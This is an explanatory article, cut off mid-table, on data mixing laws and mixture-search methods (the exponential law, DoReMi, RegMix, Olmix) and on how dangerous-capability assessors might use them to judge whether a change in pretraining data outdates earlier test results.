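# Predicting domain-specific capability from pretraining data mixture proportions

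## What is a pretraining data mixture?

A pretraining data mixture is the set of proportions in which a developer draws text from different sources, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers, when first training a language model. These proportions affect what the model becomes good at. Since 2023, researchers have fitted formulas that use the proportions to predict a model's performance on each kind of text, and developers use these formulas to choose better mixtures. People who test models for dangerous capabilities could also use them to spot when a change in the data may have made an old test result obsolete, but this use is less explored.

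Assessors, who may work for the developer or outside it, test models at intervals. Suppose an assessor tests a model in March and finds it weak at virology. By June the developer has trained a successor with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the same amount of text, but with three times the share of biomedical papers. The March result may not hold for the successor, even though the two training runs are the same size.

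Changing the mixture alone can substantially improve a model's performance. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models of one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the mixture. Their best mixture beat one that sampled each source in proportion to its size by about 12 percent on a set of test tasks, and it matched that baseline's final performance in a third of the training steps. These models are small, and the baseline is easy to beat and less refined than the tuned mixtures serious developers already use. Still, an outsider who knew only the model's size and the length of the run could not have predicted the difference.

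Regulators mostly watch training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, regardless of what the tokens contain. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that compute has become a poor indicator of what a model can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's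 essay.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the statement means the largest Claude models may have used more compute. The statement also doesn't isolate the effect of the data mixture, because better architectures, better-filtered text and more reinforcement learning all raise capability at a given level of compute. It does support the narrower conclusion that a developer can make a much stronger model without a much larger training run, and changing the mixture is one way to do so.

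### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. At each position in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Many developers follow this with midtraining, a shorter stage on a more specialized mixture, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks.

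Researchers measure how well pretraining went by the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity, and each can be calculated from the other. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as interchangeable in proposing that AI companies adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

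A loss is always measured on some particular text. During training, developers monitor the loss on the mixture itself, which can mislead because it changes when the mixture changes. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe a sharp drop in the loss of their model Soofi S when they switched to a higher-quality dataset. They attribute the drop to the switch, though they also began to lower the learning rate at that point. It is safer to compare models by their loss on a fixed sample of text kept out of training. If the sample comes from a single named part of the corpus, such as code or biomedical papers, the result is a domain loss, which is what most of the formulas predict.

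OpenAI's published curve shows loss on a single domain, code, although the debate about it has mostly treated it as a measure of general progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More code in the mixture would lower this loss even if the model improved little in other domains. Outsiders cannot tell from the curve alone how much of the acceleration, if any, came from added code.

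Losses are even harder to compare between developers, because each model family cuts text into tokens differently and each company tests on different data, as Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to predict, but each one is harder to predict. Researchers correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing the total loss on a text by its length in bytes. A loss of 2.30 per token is 3.32 bits per token, or 0.83 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. Studies of mixtures often compute bits per byte on the correct answers to test questions, which gives a smooth measure even for models too small to answer many of the questions correctly.

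### The standard scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The formula that researchers most often fit to this regularity comes from work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because the next word of a text can't always be predicted with certainty. The term *A*/*Nᵃ* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*Dᵇ* is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow. If *b* is 0.3, for example, halving the data term takes ten times as many tokens.

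This formula has no term for the mixture. *D* counts every token equally, whether it comes from chemistry or celebrity news. The constants apply to one corpus and one test text, so a developer who changes the corpus needs new ones. That is acceptable for someone planning a bigger run on the same data, but it doesn't help with the assessor's problem, where the corpus changes while *N* and *D* stay fixed. Data mixing laws, the subject of the next section, add the proportions to the formula.

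### What published mixtures look like

Most developers of leading models keep their mixtures secret. The best-documented examples come from fully open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes both the text that was available and the text the team used.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
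| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The last column shows tokens used divided by tokens available. Code made up about 1.5 percent of the available text but 6.9 percent of the mixture, so the team raised its share more than fourfold.

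Even a published percentage depends on the tokenizer used to count the data. *SwaFlow* (2026) later counted the same corpus with a different tokenizer and got 521 billion tokens of code, where the Olmo team had 409 billion, but its count of web text was only about 6 percent higher. By *SwaFlow*'s count, code makes up 8.2 percent of the corpus. An assessor comparing two developers' disclosures could mistake a gap of that size for a real difference in data.

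A single list of percentages may also describe only part of a run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives a separate mixture for each stage of pretraining. In the first stage, which covered 6.4 trillion tokens, web text made up 69.9 percent of the mixture and code 8.6 percent. In the second, which covered 1.4 trillion tokens, web text fell to 25.8 percent and code rose to 18.8 percent. Code averages roughly 10 percent over all the stages, but that figure does not show that its share more than doubled between the first stage and the second.

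To build Soofi S, the German-English model, Droste and colleagues copied the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without modification and trained it on their own data. They raised German to 15.3 percent of the text they assembled for the later, higher-quality phase. They kept the architecture identical partly so that they could attribute differences between the two models to the data. This is close to the assessor's case, except that the developers announced the change in data.

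Researchers choose how finely to divide the corpus. A domain can be a source, defined by where the text came from, or a topic within a source. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) uses 17 domains from an older public corpus called the Pile, two of which hold biomedical papers and their abstracts. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 grades of quality, for 480 bins in all. Coarser divisions leave out more detail about what the corpus contains. In the table above, a page about viruses and a page about football both count as web text, so the developer could have swapped one for the other without changing any of the six percentages.

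### Shares, trade-offs and repetition

Because the proportions sum to one, changing one of them changes at least one other. Suppose the Olmo team had doubled code to 13.8 percent. If they had shrunk everything else evenly, web text would have gone from 76.1 to 70.5 percent. If they had taken the whole increase from academic PDFs, those would have dropped from 13.6 to 6.7 percent, halving the amount of science in the training data. Both changes double the code, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same model. Mao and Du compare this to experiments on recipes, in which more of one ingredient always means less of the rest, and conclude that the effect of a domain depends on what it displaces and on what else is in the mixture. So when a developer discloses that it has "added more biomedical data", a forecaster also needs to know what was reduced to make room for it.

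A second constraint is that small domains run out of text. If a domain holds *Nᵢ* tokens and has a share *pᵢ* of a run of *D* tokens, training passes over it *pᵢD*/*Nᵢ* times on average. For mathematical web pages in Olmo 3, that came to about 4.5 passes, and a share of 10 percent would have required more than 17. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others, who found that up to four passes do negligible harm compared with fresh text and that returns then diminish. The Olmo team therefore capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes, which would have limited mathematical web pages to between 2.3 and 4 percent of the mixture, whatever share the fitted formula gave. Much specialized technical text is similarly scarce. A developer who wants a far larger share of it has to find or synthesize more, or save it for a shorter midtraining stage, where a small dataset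 can take up a large share without many repeats.

Trying many mixtures at full size to find the best compromise would take too much compute. In the Olmo 3 project, training the base model took more than 90 percent of the compute, so the team could not repeat it dozens of times. Instead, they trained small proxy models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula to the results. The proxies had 30 million parameters, while the target models they wanted to build had 7 and 32 billion. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn that a proxy only approximates the large model's behavior and so always introduces some bias.

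### What a forecast could be about

Someone forecasting the effect of a new mixture might predict domain loss, a benchmark score, or real-world capability. Domain loss is the easiest to predict, since it changes smoothly and a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. A benchmark score, such as the share of questions answered correctly on a biology test, also depends on the format of the questions, the prompt, and all the training after pretraining. Real-world capability is whether a person with access to the model could carry out a task that was previously beyond them, in a laboratory or against a defended computer network. This is what an assessor cares about, but it is the furthest of the three from what the formulas predict.

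Pretraining loss only loosely predicts scores on capability tests. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of such tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Much of this is due to reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan nonetheless calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The figures are consistent with that claim if "strong" refers to the model before any further training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes the broader complaint about OpenAI's curve that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

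## How does the loss in one domain depend on the mixture?

A data mixing law predicts the loss in each domain from the mixture proportions, for a fixed number of parameters and training tokens. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an exponential curve describes this relationship well. Theirs is the best-known version, and much of the later work either uses their formula or proposes an alternative.

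### Two domains

They started with a corpus of only two domains, code from GitHub and web pages from Pile-CC (the web portion of the Pile). They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, using five mixtures in which GitHub code made up 25, 37.5, 50, 62.5 or 75 percent of the tokens. Then they measured each model's loss on held-out code and held-out web pages.

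As a domain's share rises, its loss falls along a curve that gradually flattens. To turn the curve into a straight line, subtract a constant from every loss and take the logarithm of what remains. The remainder is the reducible loss, the part that a change of mixture can affect. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the reducible loss shrinks exponentially:

$$L = c + k\,e^{t r}$$

Here *r* is the domain's share of the training tokens. The constant *c* is a floor that no mixture gets below, *k* is the reducible loss when the share is zero, and *t*, which is negative, sets how fast the loss falls.

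Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1.0, *k* is 1.2 and *t* is −1.5 for code.

| Share of code | Reducible loss | Loss | Gain from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 2.03 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 1.66 | 0.010 |

Every ten additional percentage points remove about 14 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so each point lowers the loss by less than the one before. The fraction removed depends on the number of points added, not on the ratio of the new share to the old. An assessor who learns that a developer has tripled the share of biomedical papers therefore also needs to know the starting share. With the constants above, tripling a share from 3 to 9 percent lowers the loss by 0.10, while tripling it from 0.3 to 0.9 percent lowers it by only 0.01.

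Ye and colleagues rejected a power of the share *r*, the form the standard scaling law uses for *N* and *D*, because a negative power of *r* grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. A model that has never seen code can still predict some of it from what it learned elsewhere, and in practice its loss stays below about 10. This argument concerns behavior near zero and does not show that a power law fits worse between 25 and 75 percent, where the five mixtures lay. Ye and colleagues also say that many kinds of formula predict reasonably well.

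### The general formula

Real corpora have more than two domains, so the team added Books3, a collection of books, and varied the three shares in steps of one-eighth. Of the 45 possible mixtures, they kept the 32 that did not use up all the text in any domain. They fitted each candidate formula to a random 24 of these and tested it on the other eight.

Every candidate formula had to reduce to the two-domain law when only two domains were present, and to treat all domains alike. Four formulas met these conditions. Each adds a constant *cᵢ* to one of the expressions below, and the last three columns give the average error on the held-out mixtures.

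| Expression added to *cᵢ* | Constants | Code | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sum_j k_{ij}\, e^{t_{ij} r_j}$ | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| $k_i \sum_j e^{t_{ij} r_j}$ | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| $k_i \exp\left(\prod_j t_{ij} r_j\right)$ | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| $k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij} r_j\right)$ | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Guessing the midpoint of the observed range | none | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |

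It's easy to see why the third formula does badly. The product of three shares is the same whichever domain has which share, so a mixture rich in code and a mixture rich in books get the same prediction. The first and fourth formulas both work. The first is slightly better on code and web pages, but the team chose the fourth because it is nearly as accurate with fewer constants. With only eight held-out mixtures, the differences between the two are too small to settle much. The chosen formula is the data mixing law:

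$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\right)$$

The index *i* stands for the domain of the test text, and *j* runs over the training domains. As before, *cᵢ* is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and *kᵢ* scales the part that can change. Each *tᵢⱼ* describes how training on domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*. These constants apply to one model size and one token count.

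The table's error of 0.037 on code is small relative to how much that loss varied across the mixtures, from roughly 1 to 3. The losses on books and web pages stayed between roughly 3.0 and 3.3, so an error of the same size would be larger relative to their range. The difference in ranges also suggests that a developer's choice of mixture matters much more for some domains than for others.

Along any straight path from one mixture to another, the formula's predicted loss for a single domain either falls the whole way or rises the whole way. The lowest predicted loss for that domain is therefore always at a mixture that gives all the tokens to one domain. A balanced optimum appears only in a sum of several domain losses, because the same change in mixture can lower the loss on code and raise the loss on prose.

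As a further check, Ye and colleagues fitted the law to a different set of three domains: Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They used seven mixtures to fit it and three to test it. In a second experiment, they built two domains that deliberately overlapped. One was half Wikipedia and half general web text, and the other was half Wikipedia and half arXiv papers. The law fitted in both experiments, which used models of 70 million parameters.

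### How domains affect one another

With five domains, the 25 values of *tᵢⱼ* form a matrix with a row for each kind of test text and a column for each kind of training text. Ye and colleagues estimated such a matrix for five broad divisions of the Pile: academic text, prose, dialogue, internet text, and symbolic text (code and mathematics problems). Most pairs of domains were nearly unrelated, so the loss in a domain depended mainly on that domain's own share. But training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and training on symbolic text raised the loss on prose.

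A developer can use the matrix to calculate how the choice of text to remove affects the loss. In the code example, if scientific papers have a coefficient of −0.5 for code and web text has a coefficient of 0, a mixture of 20 percent code, 20 percent papers and 60 percent web text has a code loss of 1.80. Doubling the share of code by replacing web text lowers the loss to 1.60. Replacing all the papers instead lowers it only to 1.66, because the papers were also reducing the code loss.

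The data can determine only the differences between the coefficients *t* in a row, not the coefficients themselves. Because the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every *t* in a row multiplies the exponential by a fixed factor, and changing *k* to cancel that factor leaves the predictions the same. The sign of a single coefficient is therefore less informative than it looks. Ye and colleagues read a negative *t* as a sign that one domain helps another, but strictly it means help relative to the other domains in the mixture. The "conflict" between symbolic text and prose may mean only that training on code lowers the loss on prose less than training on the text it displaces would have.

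Other studies confirm that cross-domain terms improve predictions. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits two laws to 25 mixtures at 200 million parameters, one using only a domain's own share and the other using all the shares. The second had significantly lower error on mixtures left out of the fit. A law that uses only the domain's own share treats all the other domains as interchangeable. As the code example shows, this assumption can badly mislead a developer who cuts papers rather than web pages.

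The exponential law also allows domains to interact, but in a restricted way. When Ye and colleagues expand the exponential as a series, products such as *r*₁*r*₂ appear, so the effect of one domain depends on how much of another is present. The two domains' separate coefficients determine the size of that interaction. If two kinds of text are unusually useful together, the formula has no constant to represent that.

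Mao and Du instead fitted a quadratic formula with a separate constant for every pair of domains. In their analysis, scientific papers and code looked unhelpful on their own but favorable in combination with web text. The pairwise terms clearly improved on a formula that only added up the domains' effects. The additive formula is a weaker baseline than the exponential law, so the result doesn't show that the exponential law misses important interactions. The quadratic formula also needs many terms to describe a single loss, 153 for 17 domains.

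### Test text that matches no domain

So far the test text has come from one of the training domains, but an assessor's often would not. For example, a set of passages about enhancing viruses might draw on journal articles, textbooks, patents and forum posts in unrecorded proportions.

If the proportions were known, the solution would be simple. The loss on a test set that is 70 percent biomedical papers and 30 percent web text is 0.7 times the first domain's loss plus 0.3 times the second's. For a set of unknown composition, Ye and colleagues keep this weighted sum but treat the weights as further constants to estimate. They assume that the test set consists of some number of hidden domains, which they call implicit domains, each obeying the exponential law. Then they fit everything at once to the overall loss:

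$$L = s_1 L_1 + s_2 L_2 + \dots + s_K L_K$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the loss that the exponential law gives for hidden domain *i*, *sᵢ* is that domain's weight, and *K* is the number of hidden domains, which the researcher has to guess. On a test set that mixed five known domains, the method worked as long as *K* was at least five, and it had a lower error than fitting the five known domains separately. The error stayed low when *K* was much too large, so the team usually set *K* to 30.

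For a hazard test set, an assessor would therefore need the loss on the whole set from each of a few dozen small models trained on different known mixtures, but would not have to label the passages by source. Ye and colleagues tried this approach by training on one public corpus, RedPajama, and testing on another, the Pile, but they did not try it on hazardous text.

RedPajama has seven domains, so with 30 hidden domains the formula has more than 200 independent constants. Ye and colleagues estimated these from 20 mixtures, and very different sets of constants could fit 20 losses equally well. They point out that the formula amounts to a small neural network, and they used AdaBoost to stabilize it. AdaBoost fits a formula repeatedly, gives more weight to the cases that earlier attempts got wrong, and combines the results. An assessor could check such a fit by testing its predictions on mixtures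 left out of the fitting, but should not interpret a hidden domain as "virology" or any other subject.

The training domains still need names and known shares, too, so the law misses any swap of pages within a single domain.

*Domain2Vec* (2025) offers another way to handle mismatched labels. It describes every dataset as a blend of standard "meta-domains" and predicts the loss on each meta-domain from the mixture's overall blend. The predicted and actual orderings of mixtures had a rank correlation above 90 percent. That is useful for picking the better of two mixtures, but a good ranking does not guarantee accurate loss predictions, which matter to an assessor who wants to know how much the loss would change.

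### How many training runs the law needs

The matrix grows with the square of the number of domains. For seven domains the law has 63 constants, but they can be fitted with fewer than 63 models because each model yields a loss on every test domain, and each loss helps to fit a different row. Each row has nine constants, one of them redundant, so a developer needs to train at least eight models.

Ye and colleagues tried between 8 and 20 runs with three, five and seven domains, and found that the number of runs needed for similar accuracy did not grow dramatically with the number of domains. They attribute this to the near-zero entries in the matrix. If most domains barely affect one another, a fitting method that favors small coefficients can find the few important ones from limited data. However, their reported errors are somewhat lower than an ordinary choice of mixtures would give, because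 for each number of runs they searched for the set of mixtures with the lowest error. Likewise, for the RedPajama experiment they trained 40 of the smallest models and kept the 20 mixtures that best predicted all 40.

The choice of mixtures matters because a formula fitted to a cluster of similar mixtures gives little information about other mixtures. Ye and colleagues started each domain at the largest share its text could supply and then halved the share repeatedly, which spread the losses fairly evenly. They also limited the number of mixtures that omitted at least one domain, since these would otherwise have dominated the sample.

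In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues found that the number of runs needed to choose a good mixture grows in proportion to the number of domains. They settled on three runs per domain plus three more, or 75 for a corpus divided into 24 topics. That many runs is manageable with models of 30 million parameters, but would be a substantial project for an outside assessor with no access to the developer's data.

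### Independent tests and rival formulas

The most direct outside test of the exponential form comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*. They trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Three combinations had two domains, two had three, and one had all seven. For each combination, they varied the domains' shares and fitted the exponential law to the final losses using Ye and colleagues' code. R-squared, the fraction of the variation in the losses that the law accounts for, averaged 0.991 across the combinations and was at least 0.987 in each.

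This is good evidence, from a different team and different data, that the curve has the right shape for ordinary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the researchers describe no held-out mixtures, so the score measures how well the curve fits the points it was fitted to. In the three-domain tests, they fitted five constants to ten mixtures. The runs with two and three domains were also very short, at about 82 million tokens (calculated from the stated batch size), compared with 30 billion in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

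In the same study, the exponential law clearly failed for a mixture of books and C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The loss on books fell at first as the share of books rose, but beyond a certain share it began to rise again. Evidently, including some web text improved prediction of books more than adding further books did. The exponential law can't fall and then rise, and its R-squared dropped to 0.558. The error had little effect on the choice of mixture, because it occurred at extreme shares that nobody would choose for overall performance. In one trial, the fitted law recommended a split of 17.6 to 82.4, and a direct search found 20 to 80. The error would matter more when forecasting the loss on books itself.

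A formula with the right shape can also have badly estimated constants. With all seven domains and 40 mixtures, the law had an R-squared of 0.997. When Chen and colleagues used only ten runs on the same seven domains, the law produced a mixture whose average perplexity was 1.6 points worse than that of an equal split, which needs no runs. The law's mixture was also worse than the equal split in one three-domain test, but better in the other four tests.

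Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, provide a harder test on held-out mixtures. They reused 64 models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile, fitted several laws to some of the models and predicted the rest. The exponential law was off by 7.0 percent on average. The additive law, the one from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* that uses all the shares, was off by 2.2 percent. At a fixed size and token count it has the form

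$$L_i = E_i + \frac{1}{\sum_j C_{ij}\, r_j^{\gamma_{ij}}}$$

Dai and Zheng derived two formulas from a theory of how domains compete for a model's capacity. These did even better, at 2.1 and 1.5 percent, with far fewer constants.

The evidence against the exponential law is weaker than these percentages suggest. Its average absolute error was 0.059, close to the additive law's 0.052, so its large percentage errors probably come mostly from domains where the loss is low and a small absolute error is a large percentage of it. Dai and Zheng also searched more thoroughly when fitting the additive law and their own formulas than when fitting the exponential law. Still, the result shows that a formula with an R-squared of 0.99 in one study is not necessarily the most accurate available.

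*Olmix* helps to explain why the literature disagrees. Chen and colleagues observed that each earlier method came with its own formula and a report of how well it fit, but when they compared the formulas directly, the ranking changed with the number of training runs. A version of Ye and colleagues' law gave the best overall performance on test tasks, and Chen and colleagues used it to design the Olmo 3 mixture. They were looking for the formula that leads to the best mixture, whereas Dai and Zheng's percentages measure how closely a formula predicts the losses, which is the kind of accuracy an assessor needs.

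### Between the tested mixtures and beyond them

Ye and colleagues attribute part of their law's success to the fact that shares lie between zero and one. Predicting a new mixture therefore usually means interpolating between mixtures already tried, which is easier than extrapolating. Many smooth curves pass close to the right answer in the middle of the range, so a good fit there is weak evidence that any particular formula holds at the edges.

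The edges of the mixture range matter because hazardous domains are likely to make up only a small share of the data. Even arXiv papers as a whole made up less than 1 percent of the Olmo 3 mixture. In the three-domain experiment behind the exponential law, the smallest nonzero share was 12.5 percent.

The choice of formula can greatly change the predicted loss at small shares. Suppose that, in the invented code example, an additive law is fitted to the same losses at 10 and 40 percent, with the same floor of 1.0, an exponent of 0.5, and a fixed contribution from the other domains. At 20 percent the two laws nearly agree, with a loss of 1.89 under the exponential law and 1.84 under the additive one. At 1 percent the exponential law gives 2.18 and the additive law 2.69. The difference is even larger for the effect of the first percentage point of code, which lowers the loss by 0.02 under the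 exponential law and by 0.70 under the additive one. An assessor who wants to know whether a small amount of a new kind of text matters would therefore get opposite answers from two formulas that fit the larger shares about equally well. Only training small models with shares near zero could show which answer is right.

The formula can't predict the effect of a dataset unlike anything in the small models' training, because the matrix has no column for it. In the three-domain experiment, Ye and colleagues left out mixtures that would have exhausted a domain, so that fit provides no evidence about heavy repetition, which is common when a specialized domain is small. The formula is also smooth and can't represent a threshold below which extra data has no effect. Its constants hold for only one model size and token count, so Ye and colleagues have to combine it with separate scaling laws to make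 predictions for larger models, which introduces further errors.

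## How do DoReMi, RegMix and later methods choose a mixture?

Developers use small models mainly to find a good mixture before an expensive training run. They need to know which mixture will do best, but not how well the large model will do, so some search methods only recommend a set of proportions. Others also predict a score for any mixture, which is more useful to an assessor, who has to judge whatever mixture the developer used.

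### DoReMi

Before 2023, developers mostly set proportions by intuition, or trained many models and kept the mixture that scored best on chosen tasks. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure that needs only two small training runs and no test tasks.

They first trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on the default mixture of the Pile. Then they trained a proxy model of the same size and, at every step, compared its loss on each domain with the reference model's. The gap is the domain's excess loss, an estimate of how much the proxy still has to learn there. The proxy's loss alone would be a poor guide, because some text is hard for every model and more of it would teach little. At each step they raised the weights of the domains with large excess losses:

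$$\alpha_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\eta \lambda_j}}$$

Here *αᵢ* is the current share of domain *i*, *λᵢ* is its excess loss, and *η* is the step size, which Xie and colleagues set to 1. Suppose two domains each have a share of 0.5, with excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1. The numerators are 0.5 × *e*^0.4 = 0.746 and 0.5 × *e*^0.1 = 0.553. Dividing each by their sum gives new shares of about 0.57 and 0.43. The proxy now gives more weight to the first domain, so its excess loss there tends to shrink, which slows the shift toward that domain. At each step, Xie and colleagues also mixed in an even split with a weight of 0.001, which keeps every share above zero. They then averaged the shares over the whole run and trained the 8-billion-parameter target model on that average.

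The target model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on five question-answering and text-completion tasks than a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The two small runs used 8 percent as much compute as the large one.

DoReMi's recommended mixture raised the share of web pages from Pile-CC from 11 to 61 percent and cut the two biomedical domains together from 19.2 to 1.6 percent. Yet the target model's perplexity improved in all 22 domains, including the biomedical ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so a developer can cut both and use the tokens for text that helps in every domain. An assessor therefore can't safely infer from a twelvefold cut in biomedical text that a model has become worse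 at biomedicine. However, when the proxy and the target both had one billion parameters, the new mixture beat the default in only 19 of the 22 domains.

DoReMi recommends a mixture but doesn't predict how well a model trained on it will perform. Its search produces losses for a proxy model, which trains on reweighted losses instead of on text sampled in the chosen proportions. At one billion parameters, the proxy did worse in every domain than a model trained on the default mixture, but an ordinary model trained on DoReMi's mixture did better in most domains. Using the proxy's losses as a forecast would therefore have wrongly suggested that the new mixture was harmful.

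The recommendation is also unstable. Xie and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter proxy gave more weight to a different web corpus, OpenWebText2, than to Pile-CC, and warned that the choice of reference model can affect the result. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure with three reference mixtures on Dolma, a public corpus of 2.1 trillion tokens. Each was tested once with ample data and once with every source cut down so that text repeated as often as it would in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens. The table gives the loss on correct answers for the paper's largest models, which had about 4 billion parameters.

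| Reference mixture | Code, ample data | Code, limited data | Translation, ample data | Translation, limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.17 | 3.74 | 1.73 | 6.02 |
| Shares proportional to size | 1.18 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 2.54 |
| Hand-set shares from an earlier OLMo model | 1.12 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 2.48 |

Starting DoReMi from equal shares gave the best translation loss of all 15 methods in the study when data was ample, but the worst results on every task when data was limited, presumably because the resulting mixture repeated small sources many times. Held and colleagues were promoting their own method, but that doesn't explain such large differences between three versions of DoReMi.

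### RegMix

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single guided run with 512 independent small ones. Each run trained a model of one million parameters on one billion tokens, using a random mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. The mixtures were centered on the domains' natural proportions but ranged from nearly even to dominated by a few domains. Together, the runs used about 2 percent of the compute needed to train one model of one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens.

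They then fitted two kinds of regression to predict a model's loss on Pile-CC from the 17 shares. Linear regression assumes that each additional percentage point of a domain has the same effect, however much of it the mixture already contains. The software package LightGBM adds up the outputs of many small decision trees that split mixtures by thresholds, such as whether code exceeds 10 percent, so it can represent diminishing returns and interactions between domains without a formula for either. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. Liu and colleagues trained the large model on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

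RegMix uses tiny models to choose a mixture for a large one. It assumes that if one mixture beats another at a small size, it also does so at a large size and with more training tokens, which the paper calls rank invariance. RegMix tested this assumption on 64 models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture for 25 billion tokens. The test used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 100 percent when they are identical.

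| Regression | New 1M models | 60M models | 1B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.1% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| LightGBM | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

This is impressive because the target models were nominally a thousand times larger than the proxies. A model trained on the mixture that LightGBM recommended also had a lower loss than any of the 64 target models.

However, the test covers only how the mixtures rank. Liu and colleagues report prediction errors only for the tiny models, where LightGBM's mean squared error of 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 in the loss. They omit these errors for the larger models because losses at different sizes are on different scales. RegMix therefore predicts the loss of other tiny models, but only the ranking of mixtures for the target model.

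The test is also narrow, because it uses the loss on ordinary web pages. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that mixture rankings roughly hold across model sizes for the loss on a single training domain. Scoring mixtures on an average over diverse domains, including some outside the training data, required larger proxy models and longer runs. An assessor's test set is likely to resemble that diverse average.

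### Olmix

By 2025 there were many such methods, and they differed in almost every detail. But Chen and colleagues observed in *Olmix* that most of them train small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results, and search for the mixture with the best prediction. They identified seven choices a developer has to make in this process and tested each one while building Olmo 3. Unless otherwise noted, scores in the table are average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks, for target models of one billion parameters, so lower is better.

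| Choice | What they recommend | Evidence |
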